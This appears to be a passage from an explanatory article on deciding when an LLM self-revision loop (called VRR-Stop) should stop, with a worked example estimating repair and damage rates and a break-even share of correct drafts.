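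The grader's error rates can change between rounds as well. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models checking their own answers became worse at recognising right ones over successive rounds, and that the loop broke more answers than it fixed. This may be partly a selection effect, because answers the model recognises as right leave the loop early, and the right answers that remain are the ones it tends to misjudge.

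Finally, VRR-Stop treats every draft as right or wrong, which suits a maths answer but not a summary or an essay. One workaround is to count individual facts instead of whole drafts. In the bridge log, round 2 supplied two of the four missing facts and round 3 damaged one of the eight correct ones. Pooling such counts over many summaries would give a repair rate and a damage rate per fact, but would not measure tone or structure.

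### Measuring the two rates

A developer can estimate α and β by taking labelled drafts, revising each one once and labelling the results. The sample should come from the round at which the loop has to decide whether to stop. It should also include correct drafts that the grader rejected, because those are the correct drafts the loop will revise. Their critiques describe flaws that don't exist, so revision may damage them more often than it damages the average correct draft.

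Suppose revision repairs 20 of 50 wrong drafts and damages 10 of 50 right ones. The estimated break-even point is then 66.7% of drafts being right, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 79%. If 90% of the current drafts are right, the loop should stop, and if 40% are right, it should continue. At 70%, the sample is too small to tell whether another round would help, and keeping the current draft at least avoids running one.
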